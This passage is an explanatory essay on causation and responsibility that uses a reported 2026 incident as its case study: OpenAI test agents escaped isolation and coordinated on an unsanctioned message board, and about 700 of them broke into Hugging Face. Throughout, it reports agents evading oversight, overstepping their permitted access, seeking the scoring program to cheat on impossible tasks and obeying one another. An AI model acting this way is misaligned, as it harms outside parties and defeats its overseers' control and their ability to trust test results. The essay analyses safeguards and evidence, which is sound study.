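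Diffusion of responsibility in this sense differs from a low degree of responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's sense. Suppose that none of the nine agents tested the finished program, and that a test by any one of them would have exposed the problem. The failure to find it then depends on each agent's omission, so each omission has a degree of responsibility of 1, unlike a vote in a landslide. This is true even if each agent left the testing to the others.

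### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with tens of thousands of agents, which it had meant to keep isolated from the internet and from one another. Many escaped this isolation, and some broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI allowed outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of these took part in the attack.

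California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment without proper oversight to test models it knew were dangerous. It also accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major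 AI lab has identified.

People could explain the attack by saying that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate or that about 700 agents chose to join. Both explanations can be true, but they involve different suppositions and need different evidence.

### What if one agent had not joined?

If one of the 700 agents had stayed out, the attack would almost certainly have happened anyway. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the agents active on the board at the time joined in, and hundreds were working on the same problems. They also found an agent that judged the activity malicious and decided to avoid it, which did not stop the attack. The attack was therefore heavily overdetermined, at least with respect to most participants.

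The agents that made the important discoveries are harder to assess, because without them the other agents might have got nowhere. Some evidence suggests that others could have replaced them. Agents set up more than one message board, and at least two seem to have invented the personal mailbox independently. But this does not show that another agent would have made any particular discovery in time. To find out, someone would have to rerun the test many times without the agent that made it.

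These 700 decisions were less independent than 700 people's votes would be. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same experimental model, and nearly all had tasks from the same test. If we remove one agent, the others still share whatever they had in common, such as a tendency of the model. If that tendency had been different, hundreds of agents might have behaved differently at once. The tendency is a better candidate for the cause than any one agent's choice and, if we want to prevent another attack, better than the sum of the choices.

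Wijk and colleagues looked at what 100 of the agents wrote in their reasoning around the time they joined. An AI system sorted the reasons, and an agent could have several:

| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the program that scored the test | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

This suggests some counterfactuals but does not establish them. An agent might have joined for another reason if it had lacked the one it wrote down. A better test would be to give agents the information they were looking for and see whether they still joined.

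Some of them were also looking for it because of a mistaken belief. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They had found a way to cheat but believed the scoring program would read their records and catch them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check. If the agents had known this, most would have had much less reason to attack anyone. The false belief may therefore have been a cause of the attack, but telling agents how to cheat successfully would not be a good safeguard.

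This investigation did not cover where the agents' tendencies came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask how the motives behind such incidents arise from training and deployment. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they took instructions from one another. Testing this would require training a similar model without the cooperation training and comparing the two, much as Betley and colleagues compared models with different fine-tuning.

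### What if the safeguards had been adequate?

The claim that the attack would not have happened with adequate safeguards is true by definition if "adequate" means good enough to prevent such an attack, so it does not identify a cause. For the same reason, receiving a majority of the votes could not cause Mr B to win. A useful causal claim has to name a particular safeguard.

| What we suppose | What evidence would support the claim that there would have been no attack |
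|---|---|
| The agents could not communicate | Repeated tests in which agents work alone, with everything else the same |
| The agents could not reach the internet | Attempts by the same models to escape the improved isolation |
| All the tasks were possible | Repeated tests with only solvable tasks |
| Staff monitored the agents closely | Signs that a monitor would have noticed in time, and records of how staff responded to earlier warnings |

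On 6 July, after a security investigation, OpenAI replaced the system on which agents had been leaving messages, which erased an earlier message board. New tests began the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were communicating again. Erasing one board was not enough to prevent communication, but the agents could still reach a shared system, so a broader intervention might have worked. Similarly, stopping Suzy from throwing her rock does not save the bottle if Billy can still throw his.

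The timing of events supports the claim that better monitoring would have made a difference, provided that staff would have understood what they saw and acted on it. Agents set up the main message board late on 8 July, and the attack spread through the group on 11 July. OpenAI had more than two days in which stopping the agents would have prevented this attack. According to the complaint, the company says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

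The outside investigation can't settle these questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The effectiveness of the safeguards was outside their remit. They had good evidence about what the agents did and wrote, but not about what would have happened in a better environment.

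More than 80 alleged incidents are stronger evidence of a pattern than a single attack could be, but a count of failures does not show what caused them without a comparison to similar tests that had better safeguards. OpenAI replied that other companies have the same problem. If incidents happen under many different safeguards, OpenAI's particular shortcomings may matter less than they seem to, or every company's safeguards may lack the same thing.

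Foreseeability is also distinct from causation, since an attack can be easy to predict from earlier escapes that did nothing to cause it. California's case may not depend on this distinction, because the state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public, which could be true whatever caused the attack. But the state wants a court to order changes to the company's practices, and choosing the right changes requires knowing which would make a difference.

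Xinhua reports that OpenAI responded with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. If there are no more attacks, it will be hard to tell which of these safeguards prevented them. That may not matter to Hugging Face, but it would matter to a company that could afford only one of the three.

Rerunning the test would separate them. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents attacked a simulated outside company in eight out of ten runs under the old conditions and in one out of ten with better isolation. The probability that poor isolation was necessary for an attack would then be 1 − 0.1/0.8, or about 0.88, by the formula climate scientists use for heatwaves and on the same assumptions. But a fair rerun needs the same model, and OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers did not have access to the main one.
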